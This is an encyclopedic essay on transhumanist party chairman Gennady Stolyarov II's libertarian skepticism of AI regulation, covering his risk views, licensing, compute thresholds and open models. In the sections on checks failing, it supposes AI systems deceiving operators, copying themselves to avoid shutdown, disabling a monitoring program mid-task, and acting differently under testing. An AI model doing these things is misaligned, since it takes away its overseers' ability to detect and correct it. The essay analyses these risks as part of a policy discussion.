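# Gennady Stolyarov II's libertarian skepticism of AI regulation

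## Stolyarov's politics and his party before the AI debate

Gennady Stolyarov II is an American libertarian writer and insurance actuary. Since November 2016 he has chaired the U.S. Transhumanist Party, a small party that the journalist Zoltan Istvan founded in 2014. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to overcome human limits such as disease, aging and death. Libertarians put individual liberty and voluntary exchange first and want government power narrowly limited. Stolyarov holds both views, and he had worked out how they fit together long before governments began arguing over how to control advanced artificial intelligence.

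Four terms recur in that argument. Licensing requires a developer to get government permission before training or releasing certain AI models. Officials decide before anyone has been harmed, and they can refuse permission or attach conditions such as safety tests. Compute controls limit, track or require reporting of the computing power developers use to train AI, often above a set number of operations. Computing power is easier to police than software because chips are physical goods that officials can count.

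Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by keeping out their competitors. It can happen without bribery. A large firm can afford compliance staff and lobbyists that a newcomer cannot, so a costly rule may benefit the large firm. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds, are public. Its developer cannot recall the copies, so a rule that relies on the developer's control of its own servers stops working once the weights are released.

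### Writer, editor and activist

Stolyarov's children's book *Death is Wrong*, which calls death "the greatest enemy of us all", came out in December 2013. In it he remembers living in Minsk at age four and seeing a new ruble stamped 1991, one of the last Soviet coins. Danaylov (2018), in *Transhumanist Party Chairman Gennady Stolyarov II*, reports that Stolyarov then raised money to give more than 1,000 copies to children in 14 countries. Danaylov, who interviewed him for three hours, also introduces him as editor-in-chief of The Rational Argumentator, a magazine championing "reason, rights, and progress".

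Stolyarov's libertarian writing goes back to his teens. The first web article listed in his entry on Wikibéral, a French-language libertarian encyclopedia, is a March 2006 piece on why public utility monopolies fail, published when he was eighteen. He followed it with essays on road privatization in 2007 and 2009 and one on globalization and human well-being in 2009. In 2007 he also published a paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics* on Murray Rothbard and Hans-Hermann Hoppe, two economists who, unlike Stolyarov in his later politics, thought that markets could replace the state altogether.

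### How liberty and technology feed each other

In *Liberty Through Long Life*, Stolyarov (2013) starts from the claim, which he thinks libertarians generally accept, that people who are free to innovate produce faster technological progress. He then argues that technological progress also widens liberty in everyday life, which he thinks fewer people understand.

His main example, in the full text on The Rational Argumentator, is the internet. He writes that even in countries with legal freedom of speech, a few broadcasters and publishers with ties to the ruling elite used to decide which opinions reached the public. He calls these gatekeepers only "nominally private", so his suspicion of state power extends to companies that depend on it. The internet made dissent easier, and portable cameras let citizens record the police. He expected seasteads (settlements on floating ocean platforms)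 and space colonies to have a similar effect by letting people leave for freer places, which would put pressure on the governments they left behind. He thought Bitcoin might protect savers from central banks, despite its price swings and thefts.

Stolyarov calls this mutual reinforcement a "virtuous cycle", though he did not expect it to happen on its own. He thought life extension, his own priority, would need "deliberate, sustained, and well-funded efforts", public support and a lack of political obstacles.

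The claim that invention widens freedom is shakier than the familiar claim about incentives, that freedom speeds up invention, because governments can use inventions too. Stolyarov acknowledged this in October 2015, when he added a passage to the program of the Nevada Transhumanist Party, a state party registered that August. The passage names the National Security Agency's mass-surveillance systems among the technologies that people should oppose.

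### Legal barriers to new technology

An early fight over such barriers concerned the internet. Representative Lamar Smith introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act in October 2011 to protect American copyright owners against foreign websites carrying infringing material. As Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *When the Net Went Dark* (2012) recounts, the recording and film associations supported the bill, while digital-rights groups and technology companies attacked it, and sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit joined a worldwide day of protest. Stolyarov sided with the critics but left little record of his reasons. A note to the video of his December 2011 essay on American exceptionalism, in a listing of his own and the U.S. Transhumanist Party's videos, calls the bill "alarming" and refers viewers to Wikipedia for details.

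Stolyarov explains his reasoning much more fully on medicine. The Nevada Transhumanist Party's *Constitution and Bylaws* makes him chief executive for life, with authority to set the party's official positions and to amend the document on his own. It is a party text and may include ideas from others, but nothing could enter it without his consent.

In sections that he added in 2018, the Nevada Transhumanist Party describes the licensing of doctors as "highly monopolistic and protectionist". It argues that the American Medical Association restricted entry to the profession in the early twentieth century to raise its members' incomes, and that the resulting shortage now means high prices and long waits for patients. The party would let competing private bodies certify practitioners at several levels. A nurse or technician could then give vaccinations after a short course, while surgeons would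 still need demanding credentials because patients would insist on them. A 2020 section attacks "certificate of need" laws, which require anyone building a new hospital to show first that it is needed, under criteria that existing hospitals help to oversee. The party calls these laws "pure protectionism for the incomes of incumbents", in effect alleging regulatory capture.

The party's position on drug approval changed between 2018 and 2020. In 2018 it wanted companies to be free to sell treatments that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved, if necessary with a strong warning label and a signed consent form. Many treatments wait 10 to 15 years for approval, and the party estimated that this reform alone could bring indefinite life extension forward by more than a decade. In August 2020 it proposed replacing the FDA with a Radical Life Extension Administration, which would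 allow any treatment that had passed affordable safety testing "at a reasonably acceptable threshold". Unlike the 2018 position, this proposal would have the government decide which treatments are safe enough to sell, though with a lower standard and cheaper testing than the FDA's. The party does not define the threshold.

The best-documented case of Stolyarov helping to change a law is Nevada's Assembly Bill 226 of 2019. One version of the bill would have banned even voluntary microchip implants. Anastasia Synn testified against it before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, and in May she, Stolyarov and R. Nicholas Starr held a forum in the legislature building to show visitors how the chips work. According to The Rational Argumentator (2019), legislators then amended the bill to exempt voluntary implants. The magazine gives Synn's testimony much of the credit, though this is the campaigners'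 own judgment.

The campaigners accepted an amended bill that still barred state officials, employers, insurers and bail businesses from requiring anyone to have an implant. The Rational Argumentator reports that the changes met the vast majority of the transhumanists' concerns, though a strict libertarian might object that an employer and a worker should be free to agree on any condition they like. The campaigners were defending consent, and they were content for the law to protect it against private firms as well as the state.

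The Nevada Transhumanist Party draws the same line in general terms. It supports "maximum individual liberty" to innovate as long as nobody is defrauded or physically harmed without consent. It also opposes engineering new pathogens that might escape a laboratory and, since 2020, any weapon that can kill without a specific human command. Someone who takes an unapproved drug mostly risks their own life, whereas an escaped pathogen endangers people who never consented to the risk. On Stolyarov's premises, whether to restrict a powerful AI model therefore depends on whether it is more like the drug or the pathogen, and so on how dangerous one thinks it is.

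### The politics of abundance

In *The United States Transhumanist Party and the Politics of Abundance*, a chapter in Newton Lee's edited collection *The Transhumanism Handbook*, Stolyarov (2019) traces most of society's problems, and the ugliness of contemporary politics, to a scarcity of material resources and time. He argues that emerging technologies could relieve much of that scarcity, and that a party that speeds them up would practice a politics "more ambitious and more civil than the status quo". In a talk in August 2019, he described the obstacle as the zero-sum mentality, an evolved habit of assuming that one group can gain only if another loses.

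His summary of the chapter barely mentions liberty, but the chapter's argument combines easily with that of the 2013 essay. If technology relieves scarcity, calms politics and widens freedom, then a law that slows a useful technology does harm in all three areas, and the harm is easy to overlook because nobody can point to the cures or inventions that failed to arrive. Anyone who reasons this way will want strong evidence of danger before accepting a delay.

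The argument is weakest in its diagnosis of why people fight. They also fight over status, religion and who gets to give orders, and more goods would not obviously settle those quarrels. New technology can become something to fight over too, if a few people control it. The history of Stolyarov's own party suggests that people can disagree sharply even when they have few resources to fight over.

### A party that votes on its platform

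The national party works differently from the Nevada one. Membership is free and open to people abroad. In July 2018, the party found that 704 of its first 1,000 members could vote in American elections. By October 2019, it claimed more than 1,600 members. None of its presidential candidates has qualified for any state's ballot, so its platform is best read as a record of opinion among committed transhumanists.

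Members vote on the platform electronically and rank the options in order of preference. If no option has a majority, the party eliminates the weakest and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. Six rounds of voting in 2017 produced 82 planks, the party's term for the separate statements in its platform. A plank shows what the members who took part were willing to adopt, but Stolyarov may have written it or voted against it. It is better evidence of his views when he argues for it in person. In February 2019, according to The Rational Argumentator, he presented planks on ranked voting, shorter campaigns and AI-assisted redistricting to a chapter of Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian student group.

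The range of members is another reason for caution about treating the platform as Stolyarov's own opinions. *Against Hypocrisy*, an essay by a left-wing critic of the platform, lists progressives, centrists, communists, anarchists, socialists and libertarians among them. The critic complains that a party with such a "big tent" should not single out Stalinism and Maoism for condemnation, as one plank does. That plank's wording closely matches a section that Stolyarov had added to the Nevada program in October 2015, more than a year before the national votes began, so his drafting probably reached the members' ballot in this instance.

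In 2019 the party's members chose Johannon Ben Zion as their presidential nominee from a field of nine. On June 12, 2020, the party announced that he had left. Ben Zion declared that the party was incompatible with his techno-progressivism, a form of transhumanism that looks to active government to spread the benefits of technology. His running mate, Charlie Kam, replaced him, and Ben Zion went on to seek the Reform Party's nomination.

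The party's members had picked a techno-progressive in the first place, and the only stated reason for the split comes from Ben Zion, so the split does not prove that the party was libertarian. Stolyarov himself supported some public spending. That August he added to the Nevada program an emergency basic income of at least $1,000 a month, $100 billion a year for anti-aging research and a limit on what federally assisted new hospitals could charge. Since its founding, the Nevada Transhumanist Party had supported replacing existing welfare programs with a permanent basic income. Stolyarov has opposed laws that keep people from building or using a technology more consistently than he has opposed a large state.

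### A libertarian inside a regulator

Stolyarov has also worked for years at a government agency, Nevada's Division of Insurance, where he was a lead actuary for property and casualty insurance. Actuaries use statistics to estimate and price risks. American insurers file their rates with state regulators, whose actuaries check whether the figures justify what customers will pay.

In February 2020 Maddy Varner of The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology companies, reported on a secret algorithm that Allstate used to price car insurance. Stolyarov, whom Varner identified by his state job, complained to The Markup that drivers can't tell how to keep their premiums down when insurers' pricing is so secret and complex.

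From his job at the Division, Stolyarov knows in practice how a public body examines a mathematical model that a company would rather keep private. Many critics of regulation know this only in theory. Holding the job is not hypocritical, because a person can think that an agency has too much power, or the wrong powers, and still do useful work there. The job also does not show that he privately accepts regulation in general, and the Division's policies are not his personal opinions.

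His complaint to The Markup also fits the Nevada party's position on unapproved drugs, which called for warning labels and consent forms instead of a ban. Buyers can discipline a seller only if they understand what they are buying. Stolyarov evidently saw a problem with an insurer hiding its pricing formula, even though this does not necessarily deceive anyone and many libertarians would call the formula the company's property. His remark would equally support a law forcing insurers to explain their prices or leaving the matter to a competitor with simpler pricing.

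## How dangerous he judged AI to be, 2017 to 2022

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The U.S. Transhumanist Party makes reducing such risks a core aim and calls in its platform for more funding for research on both risk reduction and life extension. The two aims are connected because people who hope to live for centuries need the world to last that long.

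Zoltan Istvan, the party's founder, wanted government to take the lead against existential risk. His 2016 presidential campaign platform called for "stronger government awareness and policies" and listed artificial intelligence first among its examples of such risks, ahead of plagues, asteroids, climate change and nuclear war.

In June 2018, Stolyarov added a section on existential risk to the Nevada Transhumanist Party's constitution. It favors "every reasonable precaution" but singles out no technology and gives government no particular job. It notes that many existential risks come from nature and describes the "responsible development of protective technologies" as the best safeguard. That makes sense for asteroids, because deflecting one requires building something. It is less reassuring about AI, where the protective technology may be the same kind of system as the dangerous one and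 may come from the same companies.

Elsewhere, the program lists AI among the technologies the party supports and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons among those it opposes. The exception is the 2020 section on autonomous weapons, which endorses the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking to outlaw such weapons, and calls for stopping their development as well as their use. The person ordering each attack would have to be "closely familiar with the circumstances". Stolyarov was therefore willing to ban one kind of AI system to ensure that a person decided on each attack.

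### Rights for sentient machines

The party also treats some future machines as possible victims. In 2018, its members adopted version 3.0 of the Transhumanist Bill of Rights by the same kind of ranked vote they use for the platform. Article I, as quoted in a party statement in The Rational Argumentator, extends the document's rights to all sentient entities regardless of "biological or non-biological origins". But the document distinguishes seven levels of sentience and grants rights only from the fifth upward, where an entity is "lucid", or aware of its own awareness.

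Article XXV forbids holding any sentient entity in slavery. In a 2024 statement on Nevada ballot questions, also in The Rational Argumentator, the party stressed that this rule has no exceptions. BioEdge, a bioethics news site critical of the document, reports that the document also gives sentient entities a right to life and counts creating "benevolent artificial general intelligence" as a form of reproductive freedom. Both the Nevada and national parties would accept a reasoning machine as a member, and the national party would let it vote in internal elections.

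These rights would be hard to apply. A system trained on human writing can describe self-awareness fluently whether or not it has any, so its claim to be self-aware would be weak evidence. A machine that did qualify would also be hard to control, because nobody could own it or make it work against its will, and switching it off permanently might count as killing it. The Bill of Rights does oblige sentient entities to guard against existential risk, which might justify stopping a dangerous machine much as the police may stop a dangerous person. But the police usually need evidence before they act, and an engineer who is only uneasy about a system may have none.

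The legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, think that giving AI systems rights could make people safer. They expect human-level AI systems to pursue goals that people do not share, which would put the two sides in strategic competition that could turn violent, and they argue that existing law makes this danger worse. Their case assumes that advanced AI is dangerous by default, whereas the party's case for machine rights depends only on sentience. A reader can therefore accept the party's position on rights without sharing Stolyarov's confidence about risk.

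### Panels and a debate, 2017 to 2021

In January 2017, two months after becoming chairman, Stolyarov moderated the party's first expert panel, which was on AI. The questions, published in The Rational Argumentator, were balanced. The five panelists considered whether worries about existential risk from AI were genuine or "overhyped", and whether people exaggerate what AI can do. One panelist, David J. Kelley, was principal scientist at Artificial General Intelligence Inc. His biography for the event mentions military uses of self-aware systems "that do not need human interaction", which are hard to reconcile with the Nevada party's later position on autonomous weapons.

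Stolyarov spoke that July at FreedomFest, a libertarian conference in Las Vegas. The Rational Argumentator summarizes his remarks as an effort "to dispel AI-oriented doomsaying". He expected capitalism to survive for at least several decades because narrow AI, meaning AI built for particular tasks, could not take over jobs that require creative human judgment. The panel was about automation and markets, so he probably had mass unemployment in mind more than extinction. Capitalism has survived so far, but his reason has held up poorly because the leading models of 2026 are not narrow and do a good deal of creative work.

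On December 31, 2019, he recorded ten goals for humanity in the 2020s, which The Rational Argumentator printed. One, which reflected his fear of nuclear weapons, was to cut the world's stockpiles in half, though he would have preferred to abolish them. None concerned the dangers of AI. The goal closest to AI was for half of all vehicles to have at least partial self-driving by 2030, to reduce road deaths.

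On February 7, 2021, Kelley debated existential risk and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, with Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who has since become known for warning that AI could destroy civilization. A week later the U.S. Transhumanist Party invited another researcher, Correy Kowall, to comment on the debate at one of its Virtual Enlightenment Salons, a series of online discussions. The party's notice names no host or moderator for the debate and does not mention Stolyarov. The party probably hosted it, since it took place on a Sunday, the usual day for the salons. At a minimum, the party thought the dispute worth a second session and exposed its members to a well-informed pessimist's arguments. The debate is not evidence of what Stolyarov believed.

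### "2022: The Year of the Great Filter"

Stolyarov gave his own view the following year in an essay in The Rational Argumentator. He thought the war in Ukraine might be humanity's Great Filter, because it could escalate into a nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States. The Great Filter is a hypothetical barrier that stops almost all life from developing into a civilization that spreads through space. It is one possible answer to Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. Stolyarov wrote that if people got through 2022, they would never again face so much existential danger from anything man-made.

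He gave ten reasons, several of which concern the war itself. He argued that Vladimir Putin was in poor health, that the pandemic had made the public unusually warlike, and that a narrow escape would strengthen the case for disarmament. In other reasons, he dismissed rival dangers. He thought climate change was too slow to destroy the species, and that China had too few warheads, and too much trade to lose, to start a nuclear war. His ninth reason was that peace would give people time to develop technologies against asteroids, supervolcanoes and the unforeseen effects of other inventions, so existential risk would fall with every peaceful year.

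His fifth reason covers both AI and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules). He calls nuclear weapons "dumb" and immensely destructive. A warhead cannot detect that its launch was a mistake, and there is little to stop it between the order and the explosion. AI and nanotechnology work in more sophisticated ways, so he expects "many more places along the chain of events leading to calamity" where people could step in. He also thinks future versions will be safer because they will be "smart". He concludes that AI and nanotechnology will never pose the same existential risk as nuclear weapons, which he calls the most dangerous technology, past or future.

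This comparison leaves room for AI to be dangerous to a lesser degree. It also has some merit, because an AI system needs electricity, computers and usually a company to run it, and people can interfere with any of these. Julian Togelius, an AI researcher, later made the related point that predictions of AI doom lack the concreteness of nuclear war or pandemics (Togelius, 2023). But their vagueness doesn't show that the danger is small.

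Stolyarov overstates the contrast. He hoped that public opinion would restrain the hawks and that the people around Putin would push him into retirement, so he evidently believed that people could interrupt the path to nuclear war too. The path to an AI disaster may be longer, but that helps only if somebody notices the danger and can still stop it. A system being "smart" guarantees neither. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes, but it will also pursue a wrong goal more effectively if it has one.

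His confidence in "never" also deserves some suspicion. He predicted that Putin's regime would "atrophy by 2025" if the world avoided nuclear war, and Putin was still president when that year ended. In a radio interview in January 2022, before the invasion, he had already called the present a make-or-break moment and said humanity's future depended on that year, so the war gave him a specific reason for a belief he already held.

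### When the checks fail together

An example with invented numbers, not Stolyarov's, shows how much depends on the checks being independent. Suppose a disaster has to get past ten checks, each with only a 30% chance of stopping it. If the checks are independent, the disaster gets past all ten with probability 0.7^10, or about 2.8%. The intuition behind Stolyarov's argument is that many poor safeguards can together provide fairly good protection.

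Suppose there is also a 20% chance that some common cause makes all ten fail together. The disaster gets through in that 20% of cases, and in 2.8% of the remaining 80%, for a total of about 22%. Adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps. With twenty, the chance that they all fail independently falls below 0.1%, but the total stays just above 20%. The common cause could be as ordinary as a shared software flaw, or a race between companies in which everyone ignores the same warnings.

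The main objection to the 2022 essay is that an AI system that deceived its operators could be the common cause of several checks failing at once. A sufficiently capable system might do the equivalent of hiding from inspectors or talking a technician out of disarming it, which a warhead cannot do. In June 2023, Leahy discussed a popular version of Stolyarov's reassurance, that people could just turn off an AI that got out of control, in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* Turning it off works if people realize in time that they should, and if the system has not copied itself elsewhere or made itself too useful to stop.

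Stolyarov's argument assumes that the points of intervention will still be there when people need them. An AI system could undermine that assumption without bad intentions. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a long task, and the agent switches off a monitoring program because the program keeps interrupting the work. The agent would then have removed one of the points where people could intervene.

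Such a case would fall far short of extinction. The company might notice that the monitoring reports had stopped and step in, in which case another check would have worked. To cause extinction, a system would need the means to do enormous harm and would have to keep defeating every check that mattered, including people who were by then alarmed. The 2022 essay does not discuss how likely it is that all these checks would fail together.

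An AI system might also be dangerous while doing exactly what its user wants. In *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, Michael Nielsen argues that the basic danger is that such a system would confer power and make other dangerous technologies easier to create. He thinks many people find the rogue machine implausible and wrongly dismiss existential risk along with it. This objection is a problem for Stolyarov because a "smart" system could help someone make a "dumb" weapon. The engineered pathogens that his own Nevada program opposes are an example, since there are few ways to intervene once a pathogen is loose.

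Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, had already classified doubts about AI risk, compared them with other kinds of scientific skepticism and suggested ways to reduce them among AI researchers. Stolyarov's doubts deserve an answer more than a classification, because he gave a specific reason for thinking AI safer than nuclear weapons, and critics can examine whether the checks he counted on will hold.

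### The "legacy ruling elite" and YouTube

The essay's third reason is political. Stolyarov believed that around 2015 humanity had been close to a "Transhuman Era" of rapid progress. He wrote that political polarization, the pandemic and then the war kept it from arriving, and that all three benefited a "legacy ruling elite" that the new era would make obsolete. He argued that this elite used the crises to turn ordinary people and innovators against one another. If the world stayed at peace, he expected emerging technologies to displace the elite gradually, and he thought people would then be too prosperous and enlightened to tolerate a risk of extinction.

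He does not say who belongs to this elite or how it exploited each crisis. Some powerful people gain from emergencies, but others lose badly, and gaining from a crisis is different from controlling it. His forecast also depends on new technology weakening those now in power, but they may be the people best able to buy it. He does not apply his claim about the elite to AI regulation, but anyone who accepts it has a reason to distrust officials who cite an AI emergency when asking for new powers.

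His party, the U.S. Transhumanist Party, also distrusts private companies. In July 2021 it held a salon with three new officers, mostly about recruiting volunteers and tracking legislation, and YouTube blocked the recording. In a note in The Rational Argumentator, the party said it was "staunchly pro-vaccine" and had said so in the discussion. It believed an algorithm had censored the video and then rejected the appeal, "most likely with no serious human involvement". It condemned "unintelligent and unaccountable algorithms" and directed viewers to Odysee, another video platform. In January 2022 the party streamed what it called an "abridged, algorithmically compliant edition".

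A libertarian can defend YouTube's right to choose what it hosts and still resent how it chooses. In its note, the party recommended a competitor rather than a law, which is the standard libertarian remedy. The complaint also bears on the essay Stolyarov wrote the next year. YouTube had two obvious places for a person to step in, the original decision and the appeal, and the party believed that nobody had seriously done so at either. Stolyarov could reply that a smarter algorithm would have recognized a pro-vaccine video, but the appeal was there to catch that kind of mistake.

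## Licensing, compute limits and open development, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for six months. The signatories included Connor Leahy, the pessimist in the 2021 debate that Stolyarov's party had followed up with a salon. The laboratories did not pause. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reports that many of the same people later called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support.

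Stolyarov has no known public statement on the 2023 letter, licensing AI developers, compute controls or regulatory capture in AI. He was still writing about policy. *U.S. Transhumanist Party and Nevada Transhumanist Party Positions on 2024 Nevada Ballot* (Stolyarov, 2024) covers seven questions for Nevada voters, from ranked-choice voting to a tax exemption for diapers, none about AI. The other evidence comes mostly from events he joined or moderated, which show his interests more clearly than his conclusions.

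### What the party discussed

On May 21, 2023, Stolyarov took part in an online town hall on AI hosted by Zack Kopp of the website Camp Elasticity. The U.S. Transhumanist Party's event notes (2023) list "the importance of keeping AI truly open-source and broadly available" among the subjects, without naming the speaker. Stolyarov probably agreed, since the wording takes the importance of openness for granted, but the point could have come from any of at least five other participants.

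That July he sat on a panel about human skills that even advanced AI could not easily automate. In January 2024 the party held a salon with contributors to a book about a possible "tidal wave of technological unemployment", as Stolyarov put it in his notes. In 2017 he had told a libertarian audience that narrow AI could not take over creative work. The panel and the salon suggest that he came to take the threat to jobs more seriously, though he has not said so.

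Stolyarov came closest to the pause debate in November 2023, when he moderated an exchange before the U.S. Transhumanist Party. David Patterson argued that all possible technologies would exist by 2030, and David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, argued against. According to the party, Wood also spoke about governments' efforts to regulate AI and about pausing its development.

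*Future of the Transhumanist Party*, an undated interview by teamfuturism, covers why people are pessimistic about technology and the investor Peter Thiel's view that progress has stagnated. People who worry about stagnation are usually less willing to accept a pause in AI development, but the interview's description doesn't mention AI rules.

In February 2026 the party invited George Chanos, a former attorney general of Nevada, to discuss the race between great powers to build artificial general intelligence. Two weeks later, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, it held another session. One of the listed questions was what the war indicated about humanity's "place within the Great Filter" (U.S. Transhumanist Party, 2026). Stolyarov had written in 2022 that people who survived that year would never again face so much man-made danger. The party evidently regarded the question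 as open again, though asking it was not a retraction.

Tom Ross, previously the party's director of sentient rights advocacy, won its 2024 presidential nomination in a member vote in May 2023. In July 2024, Ross and his running mate, Daniel Twedt, answered questions from a FreedomFest debate among the Libertarian, Green and Constitution Party candidates. Afterward they discussed how to respond to mass automation and "the best way AI can mature". Stolyarov's notes list these topics but not the answers, so they do not establish Ross's position on licensing or a pause, still less Stolyarov's.

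### Who would enforce a pause

To enforce a pause, governments would have to find out who owns large numbers of AI chips, learn what the owners are training and punish anyone who continued. Officials would then decide who may build a technology that much else depends on, and they might keep that power after the emergency had passed.

Stolyarov has not applied this argument to AI, but parts of his program point that way. The Nevada Transhumanist Party wants to confine the president to the role the Constitution's framers intended, and to stop presidents from signing international agreements by executive order. An international pause would break that rule if the president agreed to it alone, but not if Congress approved it. In August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the party also wanted the government to immediately waive or repeal any regulation that would delay vaccine research.

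Technologist Pablos Holman argues against slowing AI development in *We're Moving Too Slow on AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine Reason. He warns that slower progress "cedes the future to gatekeepers", and thinks open competition could bring breakthroughs in energy and health. Stolyarov also complained about gatekeepers in his 2013 essay on broadcasters and publishers. But AI has gatekeepers even without a pause, because few companies can afford to train the most capable models.

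Those companies also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and avoiding AI products wouldn't protect those people from a disaster. Libertarians have long found such cases difficult, since the person creating the risk may never hurt anyone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defense of the minimal state, Robert Nozick argued that people may forbid an activity that is too dangerous to others, as long as they compensate those whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. A pause could meet that standard if the danger were great enough, though the public might owe the developers compensation.

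Stolyarov's program already accepts bans on autonomous weapons and opposes engineering pathogens that might escape. So his disagreement with supporters of a pause would be more about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and less about whether the state may ever forbid a technology. His position relies heavily on his 2022 claim that "smart" technologies are safer. Other transhumanists have rejected that sort of reassurance. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports on an online debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and three other veterans of the Extropians, a mailing list where much of modern transhumanism began. Yudkowsky once promoted superintelligence but now expects it to kill everyone.

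Some people want the ability to slow AI but do not want to use it yet. In July, signatories of a statement asked Washington to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for "pacing" AI (Fortune, 2026). They were particularly concerned about systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many signatories did not want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing. A libertarian might answer that the inspectors and reporting rules are the part of a pause most likely to become permanent. But a frightened government may act more crudely if it has not prepared.

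Liron Shapira, a podcaster who favors pausing AI, says the US government banned an Anthropic model in June 2026. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, he welcomes the ban because he thinks it proved that the state can stop AI, though he calls the reason for it "boneheaded". Supporters of a pause can take comfort from the precedent, but libertarians fear a government that bans models for bad reasons.

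### The price of a license

In November 2025 Shapira hosted a debate between Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the pause letter, and Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst. They discussed early on how to design an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would vet models before release as the FDA vets medicines. Stolyarov's Nevada party wanted to abolish the original FDA, but its proposed replacement would still have required affordable safety testing. His principles therefore count more clearly against a slow, expensive license for AI than against a quick, cheap test. Fight Aging!'s *Removing Large and Unnecessary Costs Imposed Upon Medicine*, which introduced an earlier essay of his on political priorities for life extension, called the essay's libertarianism "far more forgiving" than the blog's own.

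AI systems may be hard to test cheaply. Researchers running a drug trial can count deaths and side effects in people who took the drug, but an AI evaluator has to judge what a system might do in situations that have not arisen yet. The system may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

A safety rule can become a barrier to competitors if it is expensive to follow. If a license requires every developer to spend $5 million on testing, legal work and paperwork, that is 50% of the budget of a startup that spends $10 million a year, but 0.05% for a company that spends $10 billion. The large company gains overall if the rule keeps out even one rival that would have reduced its profits by more than $5 million.

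This uneven burden becomes regulatory capture when the large company uses its position to shape the rule. The regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it oversees. They advise on the tests and naturally recommend the ones their employers already run. Those companies may later hire the officials their employees advised. The regulator may come to see the industry as the largest companies do.

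In Stolyarov's program, the Nevada Transhumanist Party makes a similar complaint about federal contracting, which it says favors "politically connected incumbent firms" that are good at navigating the system, whether or not they do the best work. The party also attacks medical licensing and hospital permits, so an objection to AI licensing is easy to predict.

One answer is to exempt small developers, much as Stolyarov's party would exempt purchases from small businesses from its proposed sales tax. The tax would apply only above a revenue threshold, partly because setting up tax reporting would be "onerous" for small businesses. SB 53, the AI safety law that California passed in 2025, imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The $5 million license would cost a developer at that threshold 1% of its annual revenue. But an exempt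 small company can also build a dangerous model, especially if training gets cheaper.

Companies also lobby against rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" portraying AI regulation as an obstacle to innovation, and a complete reversal in the federal government's stance. Stolyarov called the Republican and Democratic parties' opposition to ranked-choice voting in Nevada "quite revealing" about what threatened their power. By the same reasoning, a big AI company's opposition to a safety law would suggest that the law threatens the company. The inference is unreliable in both cases, because incumbents sometimes oppose a bad rule for good reasons, and a company can support one rule while fighting another.

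Regulatory capture can also produce weak regulation. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues warn that capture could undermine safety and transparency as well as innovation. A captured licensing office might approve whatever the largest companies submit while turning away everyone else. Both libertarians and people who fear human extinction from AI would have reason to oppose such an office.

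A skeptic of AI regulation can still support some laws, as Ball did. Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for a podcast, reports that he worried about regulators "captured by AI interests" and opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. A year later, Ball supported another California bill, SB 53. He still feared capture, but SB 53 required less than SB 1047, and the abilities of new "reasoning models" had made the dangers seem more real.

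### Computing power as a measure of danger

Ball also objects to regulating models by the computing power used to train them. In Wiblin's summary, he would rather regulate companies. Computing power appeals to regulators because they can measure it before a model exists, whereas they can test the model's abilities only afterward. SB 53, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations.

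A compute threshold can be a poor guide to a model's capability because it is based on how much computation went into training, not how well the developer used it. A developer with better algorithms or cleaner data can get a stronger model from less computing power, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than one above it. If the developer keeps the figure private, outsiders may not know which side of the threshold a model is on.

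A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a quarter each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 next year and about 6 × 10^24 the year after. If a regulator leaves the threshold alone, it will soon miss the models it was meant to catch. If the regulator keeps lowering it, the rule eventually covers universities and small firms, bringing back the burden that an exemption was supposed to remove.

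Compute still matters, because a laboratory discovers better algorithms by running experiments, most of which never become products. The final training run may be modest even when the research behind it used a great deal of computing power. A limit on a company's total research compute could slow progress even where a limit on each model would not, which is a reason to take Ball's advice and look at companies.

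Total compute is also a flawed measure. A company with a billion users needs enormous computing power just to answer them, and those answers don't make its next model more dangerous. A regulator would have to inspect the company's operations to separate research from ordinary service. It may be better to use a compute rule to decide which companies to examine, and to judge danger by testing what their models can do.

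How intrusive this would be depends on who has to report. Stolyarov's Nevada program opposes mass surveillance. Inspecting a few dozen data centers would be far less intrusive than reading everyone's messages, but tracking every graphics card hobbyists buy would be much closer to what the program condemns.

### Open models

Many libertarians would rather spread AI widely than control it centrally. If people can run open-weight models without asking the developer, no single company can set the terms on which they use AI. In comments to the federal government, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes open models as general-purpose technologies that are "truly global in nature". If he is right, a restriction in one country may only move the work to another.

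Stolyarov's program generally favors openness. The Nevada Transhumanist Party wants open-source education and free public access to federally funded university research. It also wants shorter medical patents, arguing that a patent stops others from improving a treatment for years. Outsiders likewise cannot build on a closed AI model without permission, although its developer can keep it secret without a government-granted right such as a patent.

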